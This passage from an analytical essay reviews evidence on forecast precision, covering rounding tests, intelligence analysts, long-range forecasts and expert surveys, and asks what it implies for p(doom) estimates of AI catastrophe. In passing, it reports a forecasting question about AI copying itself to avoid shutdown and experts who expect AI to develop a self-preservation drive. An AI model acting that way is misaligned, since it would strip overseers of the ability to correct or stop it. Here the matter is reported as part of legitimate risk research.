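Rounding every forecast in the lowest bin (those below about 15%) to 7.1% made the full group's Brier scores 3.4% worse on average, but the score on the median question improved by 0.5%. Superforecasters' scores got worse on both measures, by 86% on average and by 32% on the median question. The results for forecasts above 85% are identical, because a forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance of happening also gives it a 90% chance of not happening.

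Friedman and colleagues repeated the analysis with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster assigned to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score does. When an event happens after a forecast of 1%, rounding the forecast up to 7.1% reduces the Brier penalty only from 0.98 to 0.86, but it cuts the logarithmic penalty from 4.6 to 2.6. By the logarithmic measure, rounding the lowest forecasts improved the full group's scores by 1.1% on average and 7.5% at the median, but it worsened superforecasters' scores by 55% at the median.

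According to the paper's abstract, its main finding does not depend on the scoring rule. That is true for most of the probability scale, but not for ordinary forecasters' predictions near 0% or 100%. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, studied forecasts of world events and found that conclusions can vary greatly with the rule. Neither the Brier score nor the logarithmic score is simply the correct one. The Brier score differs little between forecasts of 0.1% and 1%, although that difference matters a great deal if the event is a disaster, while a single surprise can dominate a logarithmic score.

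Ordinary forecasters seem to have used very low figures too freely. The 2015 draft supports this, because the official scale's narrow bin for chances of 1–5% improved many of their forecasts by making them less overconfident. Having narrow bins at the ends makes the scale's other bins wider, and forecasts in those wider bins got worse.

As the formula for b shows, rounding can help even when the events given higher figures really are more likely, provided that the real difference is less than about half the stated one. A median improvement of 0.5% therefore doesn't show that the forecasters' 2% events and 14% events were equally likely to happen. But a reader who took an ordinary participant's 2% literally would probably have been too reassured.

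### How many bins the forecasts support

Friedman and colleagues tested how finely people could distinguish probabilities by rounding the forecasts to two bins, then three, and so on. They stopped at the smallest number of bins that did not detectably worsen the typical score. Across 375 questions, this number averaged 6.1, and it exceeded seven on 42% of them. For the average superforecaster it was 11.3, compared with the 101 bins needed for whole percentages from 0 to 100.

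The average of 6.1 bins pools everyone who answered a question, so it overstates how well ordinary individuals did. The researchers' regression implies about 3.6 bins for a man of average age and accuracy who never became a superforecaster, and almost the same for a woman. Such a person's record usually couldn't justify using even the seven official terms.

These numbers depend partly on how much data was available. Small losses in accuracy are hard to detect in a short record, so someone who answered more questions would tend to get a higher number without being more skilled. The figures of 3.6 and 11.3 therefore estimate how many distinctions can be detected in a record, and a person may be able to make finer ones.

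Mellers and colleagues (2015) ran a similar test in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*. Rounding forecasts to the nearest ten percentage points made superforecasters significantly less accurate. The other groups lost accuracy only when their forecasts were rounded to the nearest third. Ten-point steps divide the scale about as finely as 11 bins do, so the two analyses agree fairly well on how much rounding it takes to visibly reduce superforecasters' accuracy.

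Collins's *Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* highlights the book's finding that people who forecast in single percentage points were more accurate than those who used only multiples of five, who were in turn more accurate than those who used only multiples of ten. This pattern doesn't show that finer distinctions improved accuracy, because careful people may both forecast well and avoid round numbers. When Friedman and colleagues accounted for accuracy, effort and training, they found that the forecasts of people who used fewer multiples of ten did not justify dividing the probability scale into more bins than other people's forecasts did. About half of all forecasts in the data were multiples of ten, and another quarter were other multiples of five.

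Training added about two-thirds of a bin and working in a team about four-tenths. Both effects are probably real, because the organisers assigned training and teams at random. Education, numeracy and reasoning test scores predicted almost nothing once the researchers accounted for accuracy, so on this evidence Kent's "poets" have no special reason to avoid numbers.

### What the rounding test leaves out

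Because everyone in the tournament answered in percentages, Friedman and colleagues could measure the effect of rounding those numbers, but not how well the forecasters would have done if they had thought in words from the start. They reply that an analyst has to place a judgment on the number line anyway to choose the right official term. They add that nobody can score a "high confidence" forecast without knowing whether it meant 70% or 90%.

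This second difficulty affects any study of forecasts in words. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), for instance, compared analysts' reports with a crowd's forecasts of the same events by having readers guess what probabilities the analysts' phrases meant. A bad score could then mean that the analyst forecast badly or that the readers misread the analyst.

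Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser randomly assigned security officials to use words or numbers, and those who used numbers scored worse. This doesn't contradict the tournament result, because the experiment's scoring gave no credit for finer distinctions. Its participants also lacked the tournament's months of practice and feedback. Asking a novice for a percentage may well encourage overconfidence, even if a practised forecaster's percentages contain information that would be lost in words.

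The tournament's questions also had to resolve while it was running. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, with a standard deviation of 80 days. To check that easy questions didn't explain the result, the researchers excluded forecasts of at most 5% or at least 95% made in a question's last two weeks. They divided the rest into three groups by time remaining and found broadly the same pattern in each. In the 2015 draft, rounding reduced accuracy less for forecasts made more than 83 days ahead, the longest-range group. Friedman and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether precision helps with forecasts several years ahead.

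### Canadian intelligence analysts

The tournament relied on volunteers, mostly American men, whose mistakes had no consequences for policy. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied professionals. From 2005 to 2011, analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government gave their forecasts numeric probabilities, which appeared in the internal versions of their reports but not in the finished ones. One forecast gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

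Mandel and Barnes had experts determine the outcomes of 1,514 cases. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of them, and their average Brier score was 0.074. They were underconfident, whereas studies usually find that experts are overconfident. Their stated probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by 12.7 points, almost as much as 15% differs from 2%.

Because the errors were systematic, Mandel and Barnes could correct most of them by making the forecasts more extreme. They changed 25% to 10%, 10% to 0, 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%, which reduced the typical gap between the forecasts and the actual frequencies to 4.6 points. They chose these corrections using the same forecasts, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones. Still, the case shows that a forecaster's numbers can be well off the actual frequencies while their order is highly informative.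 When an analyst gave one event 10% and another 25%, the difference was usually informative, even though both figures were too high.

The study doesn't test fine distinctions, because the analysts could choose from only nine values: 0, 10, 25, 40, 50, 60, 75, 90 and 100%. An analyst who thought the chance was 2% or 15% could not record that estimate.

Tetlock and Mellers, who had led the Good Judgment Project, suspected in *Judging political judgment* (2014) that the questions in the Canadian study had been easy. They pointed out that 96% of the forecasts covered less than a year and that more than half got perfect or nearly perfect scores. Easy questions can raise a forecaster's score, just as a weather forecaster in Phoenix can score better than one in St Louis because the weather in Phoenix varies less. Experts had rated the difficulty of each question afterwards, when hindsight could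 make a surprising result look predictable. Tetlock and Mellers concluded that neither this study nor their own had shown that analysts are typically well calibrated.

Mandel and Barnes answered some of this in a larger study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. They could score 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts, after translating the analysts' words, such as "likely", into numbers. Again, the analysts were very well calibrated but underconfident. They did as well on the authoritative key judgments as on other forecasts, which counts against the idea that easy topics explain the result. However, the study could only score forecasts whose outcomes could be checked.

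The Canadian findings suggest that using vague language to guard against overconfidence can make some forecasts less accurate. Rounding low forecasts upwards helped many tournament participants because their figures were too extreme. The Canadian analysts' figures weren't extreme enough, so raising their lowest forecasts to the middle of a wide bin would have increased the error. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* notes that analysts' training warns them about overconfidence but virtually ignores underconfidence, which could make their forecasts less informative. An agency has to score its forecasts to find out which problem it has, and most intelligence organisations don't do this, according to Mandel and Irwin (2021) in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*.

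### Thirteen points and one point

Eleven equal bins are each about nine points wide, so a forecast of 2% falls in the first bin, and forecasts of 15% and 16% both fall in the second. The evidence supports treating 2% and 15% as different forecasts when they come from superforecasters, at least on questions like those in the tournament. The support is weaker for everyone else, because six bins would each be about 17 points wide, which is more than the 13-point gap between the two figures, and ordinary forecasters' lowest figures were the least reliable part of their record. Even so, using only three confidence levels, which puts both figures in a single bin for everything below a third, clearly made the whole group's forecasts less accurate.

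These studies don't show that anyone can tell 15% from 16%, and they couldn't have, because they had too few questions to detect such a small difference. Suppose a set of unrelated events each has a true chance of 15%. A forecaster who always says 15% will beat one who always says 2% by an average of 0.13², or 0.0169. After about 120 questions, that expected lead is twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Against someone who always says 16%, the expected lead is only 0.0001, and reaching that threshold takes about 20,000 questions. Friedman and colleagues had 380, and many of those would have had chances far from 15%.

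So the tournament provides neither proof that the last digit is noise nor evidence that it isn't. The digit may still help a forecaster keep track of evidence. In their 2015 draft, Friedman and colleagues imagine an analyst who thinks that sending aid to Ukraine has a 30% chance of working and then receives a small piece of encouraging news. With numbers, the analyst can move to 32%, and several such changes may add up to a large one. With words, the analyst has to remember every small change until there are enough to justify a new term. But a reader who sees only the final "32%" has little reason to prefer it to "about 30%".

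## Whether the geopolitical evidence carries over to AI catastrophe

The tournament showed that forecasters' percentages contain information that coarser language would lose. To defend p(doom) with that result, one has to infer that people whose fine distinctions proved informative on resolved questions also make informative distinctions about AI catastrophe. Nobody can check this directly, so the inference depends on how much the two kinds of question have in common. They differ in at least five ways:

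| | Tournament questions | "Will AI have killed everyone by the end of 2036?" |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the outcome | 76 days on average | ten years |
| Feedback | scores and leader boards | almost none |
| Similar past cases | usually some | none that people agree on |
| Probabilities involved | the whole scale | for many people, a few per cent or less |
| Reason for asking | researchers could settle the answer in time | the answer matters |

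A difference between geopolitical questions and questions about AI catastrophe weakens the inference only if the forecasters' skill depended on something the AI questions lack. If they forecast well only with regular feedback, their forecasts for 2036 would not be useful, but forecasters who understand what causes an outcome might be worth consulting even about events decades away.

### Five, ten and twenty-five years

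In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and well-educated generalists to forecast events up to 25 years away. The last of these questions resolved in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024). Some questions were about whether a country such as Pakistan, Iran or Sweden would declare itself a nuclear power. Others, put only to the 1997 group, were about whether a country's borders would change or a region would break away.

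The researchers compared the forecasters with a benchmark that used the actual frequency of such events as its forecast for every country. Nobody could have known those frequencies in advance, so the benchmark was hard to beat. The table gives average Brier scores.

| Topic and horizon | Events that happened | Benchmark | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
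| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scores get worse over longer periods partly because more events happen, which increases the benchmark's error too. A fairer measure is the share of the benchmark's error that the forecasters avoided. On borders, both specialists and others avoided about a third of it at five and ten years, but only about an eighth at 25. The nuclear specialists avoided about two-thirds at ten years and half at 25, while the others avoided about a third and a fifth. These fractions are rough because the published scores have only two decimal places.

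So skill fell with time, but more on some subjects than others. The nuclear specialists gave an average 25-year probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. For specialists on borders, the corresponding averages were 37% and 14%.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the nuclear specialists had sounder science to draw on, since the requirements for building a bomb are much better understood than the causes of secession. They think a handful of questions might have been enough to reproduce the specialists' forecasts: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is in danger, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions stop it. An estimate of AI catastrophe depends partly on fairly regular trends, such as the growth of computing power, and partly on things that look more like the border questions,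 such as how rival governments will behave.

Critics of p(doom) often suspect specialists of exaggerating the danger they study. Tetlock and colleagues expected this of nuclear specialists, who had a professional interest in the threat. Forecasters did overestimate the spread of nuclear weapons, but the specialists overestimated it less than the others. When specialists put a country's chance of acquiring nuclear weapons above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters. This is some evidence against assuming that people who study a danger always inflate it, though only 15 of the forecasters counted as nuclear specialists.

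To give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, the researchers chose slow-changing variables for which change was uncommon but not unheard of. They concede that a sceptic could attribute the results to easy questions in a calm period of history. The study therefore shows that long-range skill is possible, but not how common it is.

The data also show very little about precision. Forecasters could answer only in multiples of 10%, from 0 to 100%, and the instructions told them to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. Someone who believed 2% had to answer zero, and someone who believed 15% had to choose 10% or 20%. Coarse distinctions held up over 25 years on one of the two topics, but nobody can tell from these data whether finer ones would have.

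The forecasters' figures for different horizons also fitted together rather badly. If a risk is constant and amounts to 10% over five years, it comes to 19% over ten and 41% over 25:

1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

Most people whose five-year figure was 10% or more gave 10- and 25-year figures that were too low by this formula. On average, people's longer-term figures were eight percentage points away from what their five-year figures implied. The coarse scale accounts for some of this, and a real risk needn't stay constant. But eight points is more than half the distance between 15% and 2%, so a person's p(doom) for the next decade may not be a reliable guide to what they would say about the century.

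There are few other long-range forecasts to compare with these. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, people have often worded such forecasts too loosely for anyone to score them. For example, a 1975 forecast that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000 could mean one gigabit a second or several hundred. Open Philanthropy adds that even when the wording is exact, the agency that measured the quantity may have stopped doing so by the time the forecast falls due.

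### Nuclear war and other small chances

In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945. This question is closer to AI catastrophe than the others. The nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 5% over ten years and 11% over 25, while the other forecasters gave 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better, at 0.01 against 0.06.

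If there had been a nuclear war before 2007, the order would have reversed, and the specialists would have scored 0.85 against the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues call this a cautionary tale, because any sudden disaster will embarrass whichever group had been more dismissive of it. They add that we can never know whether the true annual risk in those years was 5% or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war would still be about 28%, so the absence of one doesn't rule out that figure.

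Over longer periods the two groups nearly agreed, putting the chance at 29% and 30% over 50 years, and at 40% and 42% over a century. So even if the specialists' skill carries over to longer horizons, it doesn't help us decide which figure to believe for 2097.

Small probabilities are also hard to check because it takes many questions to tell them apart. If unrelated events each have a 2% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 2% should beat one who always says 4%, but it takes nearly 800 questions before the expected lead is twice its standard error. Tetlock and colleagues had 82 questions on weapons and borders, and most of the events that happened were not ones a sensible person would have put at 2%. In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters' low figures held up well, whereas rounding up the lowest figures often improved ordinary forecasters' scores. Relying on a p(doom)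 of 2% rather than 4% therefore means assuming that the speaker's low figures are as reliable as superforecasters' were, which nobody has tested on this subject.

### Feedback, and questions that somebody can settle

Superforecasters improved partly by repeatedly finding out how accurate their forecasts had been. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, write that tournaments are badly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find near-term events that stand in for the ones people care about. This view carries some weight coming from Tetlock, a leading promoter of tournaments. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, similarly considers excellent forecasters an "imperfect fit" for long-term questions about AI.

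Still, the nuclear specialists had no feedback on 25-year forecasts either. They answered once, at about one country a minute, and their answers were informative. So people who understand what drives an outcome don't always need practice on that exact kind of question. But feedback is also how we find out who has that understanding. Credentials don't reliably show it, since the border specialists' were just as good as the nuclear specialists' and their forecasts were no better than anyone else's.

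*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) also points out that experts craft tournament questions to be unambiguous and measurable, which most real problems are not. This objection has less force for extinction by 2036, since there would be little ambiguity about whether it had happened. But people arrive at such a forecast through much less clear questions, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests shares its developers' aims, and nobody has a record of answering those correctly.

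### Forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, to which Tetlock belongs, has tested people on AI itself. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on those questions.

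Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results AI systems later achieved, as listed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
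| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results probably reflect the same rapid improvement in AI, so they count for less than four separate surprises would. The specialists came closer on these questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions, so the specialists apparently weren't better forecasters in general. They also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, and there they were less accurate. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

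Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On such questions, a forecaster does well by expecting the world to stay much as it is. Whether that expectation is sound for AI catastrophe is close to the centre of the dispute. People with a low p(doom) often argue that predictions of doom have always failed, and people with a high one reply that nobody has built anything smarter than humans before. A good record on questions where little usually changes doesn't settle which of them is right.

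The institute then sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their risk estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Asking the best short-run forecasters would therefore not clearly identify the right p(doom). But 38 questions give a noisy measure of skill, and only some of them concerned AI, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest relationship.

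More recent forecasts went wrong in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself against 18 months of progress. Many of the forecasts came from a Forecasting Research Institute panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
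|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% solved by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | most panellists: 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
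| Large effects on GDP and employment | most forecasters: not yet | not yet |

Todd's own forecasts on the first two measures were higher than most people's. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, even the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters gave forecasts for 2030 that started at 60%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd estimates that developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

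The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work everywhere else seem to break down. AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Alexander also reports that AI forecasters tested by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election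 result would affect the chance of a crash. Their skill did not fully carry over even to a similar kind of question, and a p(doom) depends on several conditional judgments about what would follow if somebody built superintelligence.

Some experts Alexander consulted don't think there is a problem, and their view has some merit. Events that good forecasters put at 5% should sometimes happen, and many of the recent misses are hard to count separately because they followed from a single underestimate of how fast the models would improve. Todd attributes his own errors partly to such a judgment. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

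Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* offers better evidence that people can forecast AI. It compares the median forecasts of 421 survey volunteers for the end of 2025 with the results. They expected AI to solve 40% of FrontierMath, and it solved 40.7%. They expected a score of 1.1 on a test of machine-learning research tasks, and it scored 1.13. They were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and seven points too high on a software one. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI surpassing humans at every task would lead to something as bad as extinction, so a high p(doom) is at least compatible with sensible forecasts of AI progress.

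The same volunteers did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected the revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion a year, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected about 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but the figure was closer to 0.6%. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected them later. Epoch AI reports that the AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited the volunteers mainly through X and its own monthly newsletter. That may explain why they were more inclined than the superforecasters to expect fast progress.

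### Two ways to read the errors

One reading is that these errors discredit the same people's estimates of catastrophe. If superforecasters gave 2.3% to a mathematical result that arrived three years later, there seems little reason to trust them with a small probability of extinction, which involves the same uncertainty about AI and much more. This counts most heavily against low estimates, because the people who gave them also underestimated AI the most. But a critic can extend the argument to everyone, since the specialists were wrong too, and their smaller errors about exam scores don't make them authorities on catastrophe.

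This reading supports a weaker conclusion than critics usually want. If forecasters are unreliable about AI, an outsider should be less confident that the risk is 15%, but also equally less confident that it is negligible. Forecasters' errors therefore give a minister no new reason to act as if the risk were zero.

On the other reading, the errors concern one input to the estimate, and we know which way they went. Suppose that in 2022 somebody gave a 20% chance to superintelligence arriving by 2036, and a 10% chance that it would kill everyone by then if it did arrive. Their p(doom) for 2036 was

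0.2 × 0.1 = 2%

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2036 and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, for a product of 2%. If later progress persuades them to raise the first figure to 60%, the product becomes 6%. If they become certain that superintelligence is coming by 2036, it becomes 10%. It can't reach 15% unless they also raise the second figure, and benchmark scores contain little evidence about whether superintelligence would cause a catastrophe.

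The arithmetic supports the second reading, but the correction is less simple than it suggests. Faster progress may also change the second figure, since it could leave less time to make AI systems safe or provide AI that helps make them safe. The direction of future errors is also uncertain. Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards, and people who have learned to expect surprises may begin to overshoot.

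The rest of the estimate also depends on matters where forecasters have done worse. Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents and companies to shape what the models said about their feelings. But he wrongly expected the internet to split into separate ideological systems, and AI propaganda spread less than he feared. *AI 2027*, a later scenario he worked on, was roughly right about the technology but wrong about China bringing its AI laboratories together by mid-2026. Nardo argues that politics will increasingly decide how AI turns out, and that nobody can forecast politics by extending a line on a graph. The results on the border questions from 1997 also support this argument.

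### What carries over

The tournament showed that using vague language instead of percentages loses information on questions that resolve within months, contrary to what officials who preferred such language had assumed. There is no obvious reason to expect otherwise for AI. Someone who has studied for years how AI systems fail might know more than "unlikely" conveys, even if they know much less than "15%" suggests. Critics who want to replace that person's number with a word should therefore explain why nothing would be lost, and defenders of numbers should explain what the number adds.

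The 2022 forecasts are a small example of how words can hide differences between forecasters. Superforecasters gave an AI gold medal in mathematics a 2.3% chance and specialists gave it 8.6%, but both would have been "very unlikely" on the UN climate panel's scale. Because both groups gave numbers, the Forecasting Research Institute could see that the specialists had thought the result nearly four times as likely, and could measure how far off each group was. Similarly, Mandel and Barnes could correct the Canadian analysts' figures only because the analysts had written them down.

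The tournament's measurements of precision don't carry over in the same way. The average superforecaster's record could support about 11 bins on questions that closed within a few months and covered the whole range of probabilities. Nobody has run that test on ten-year forecasts, forecasts of AI progress or chances near zero. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, conclude that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to judge calibration. They find that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the risks. The right number of bins for p(doom) could be ten or two, so anyone who applies the superforecasters' 11 or dismisses all the figures as noise is guessing.

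More of the 2022 questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and specialists 9%, a relative difference about as large as that between 2% and 15%. If he has affirmed it, the result will favour the specialists' figure by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' figure by only about 1.09 to one and leave the disagreement almost unchanged.

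## How much the estimates change with the person and the question

Nobody can yet score a p(doom) for accuracy, but researchers can check how steady it is across similar questions. If someone who says 15% would have said 2% to a slightly different question, the second digit of the 15% is meaningless, and the first may be too. Disagreement between people is weaker evidence of false precision, because two people can each hold a steady, carefully considered estimate and still differ a hundredfold if they believe different things about AI.

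### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament mainly covered the period up to 2100, though the short-run ones have begun to resolve. Participants estimated the chance that AI, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and other dangers would cause human extinction or a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview with the Forecasting Research Institute's research director about how the tournament worked. Participants first answered in private, then argued online in teams. The institute paid cash prizes to those whose comments and explanations their teammates found most useful.

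| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

The medians don't show how widely estimates varied within each group. The middle half of the AI experts' answers on extinction by AI ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from near zero to 1%. At least a quarter of the AI experts gave a lower estimate than the median superforecaster. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that seven of 163 forecasters put the chance at exactly zero.

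Months of argument did little to resolve the disagreement between AI experts and superforecasters. In the private first stage, the median forecast for extinction by AI was 6% among the experts and 0.5% among the superforecasters. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had fallen from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with 12 times at the start.

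The gap between two groups can shrink in percentage points without their views converging. If both groups had halved their odds of extinction after reading the same reassuring news, the experts would have gone from 6% to about 3.1% and the superforecasters from 0.5% to 0.25%. The gap would have nearly halved, although neither group had moved towards the other's view. Dropouts could also have lowered the experts' median without anyone changing their mind. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters.

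Karger and colleagues think the deadlock would be puzzling if participants had weighed clues about the future methodically. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their view, especially when no result is likely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. You would expect the same pattern from someone who thinks the danger begins only when AI surpasses people, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts came from bias or from a different theory.

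People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from a general sense of how fragile the world is rather than from knowledge about AI. Karger suggests, more charitably, that someone who expects AI to make biological and nuclear weapons more dangerous ought to give high estimates for all three.

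### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median worried participant spent 31. They all estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

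The worried group's median went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups still disagreed, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

Participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups' estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A typical pair of opponents were almost 23 points apart, and learning the answer to one of the top questions would be expected to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points.

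The sceptics and the worried participants agreed on more than their figures suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would lead to a severe outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. The worried group put it at 40%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans around 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this around 2450.

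This is good evidence that much of the disagreement about 2100 isn't noise. Someone who expects the decisive change in 2450 rather than 2045 should give a low figure for this century. The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the example of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and the other expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Critics could attribute this to people who are already worried reading more about the subject, and the survey can't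 rule that out.

The lack of agreement also suggests that "0.1%" and "20%" were fairly stable descriptions of what these groups believed. After eight weeks of hearing the opposite case, the sceptics' median was only a fifth higher than before, which is quite steady for such a small probability. Some of that steadiness may come from people remembering the number they gave last time and wanting to look consistent. A stable belief can still be badly wrong, and at most one of these figures can be close to the right credence on the evidence both groups had seen.

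An outsider who trusts both groups equally has the harder problem of combining their estimates. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5%. Forecasters use both kinds of average, and the choice changes the outsider's p(doom) by a factor of more than six, a gap that rounding the original figures would not remove.

### What counts as a catastrophe

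The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent figures from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it surveys repeatedly. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median forecasts were 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports what experts said when told to assume a particular rate of progress.

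| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

So experts' figures for 2050 and 2100 change about fivefold depending on how fast AI progresses. Two panellists who said 2% and 10% for 2100 might agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be and disagree only about which kind is coming. Their numbers would then be informative despite being far apart.

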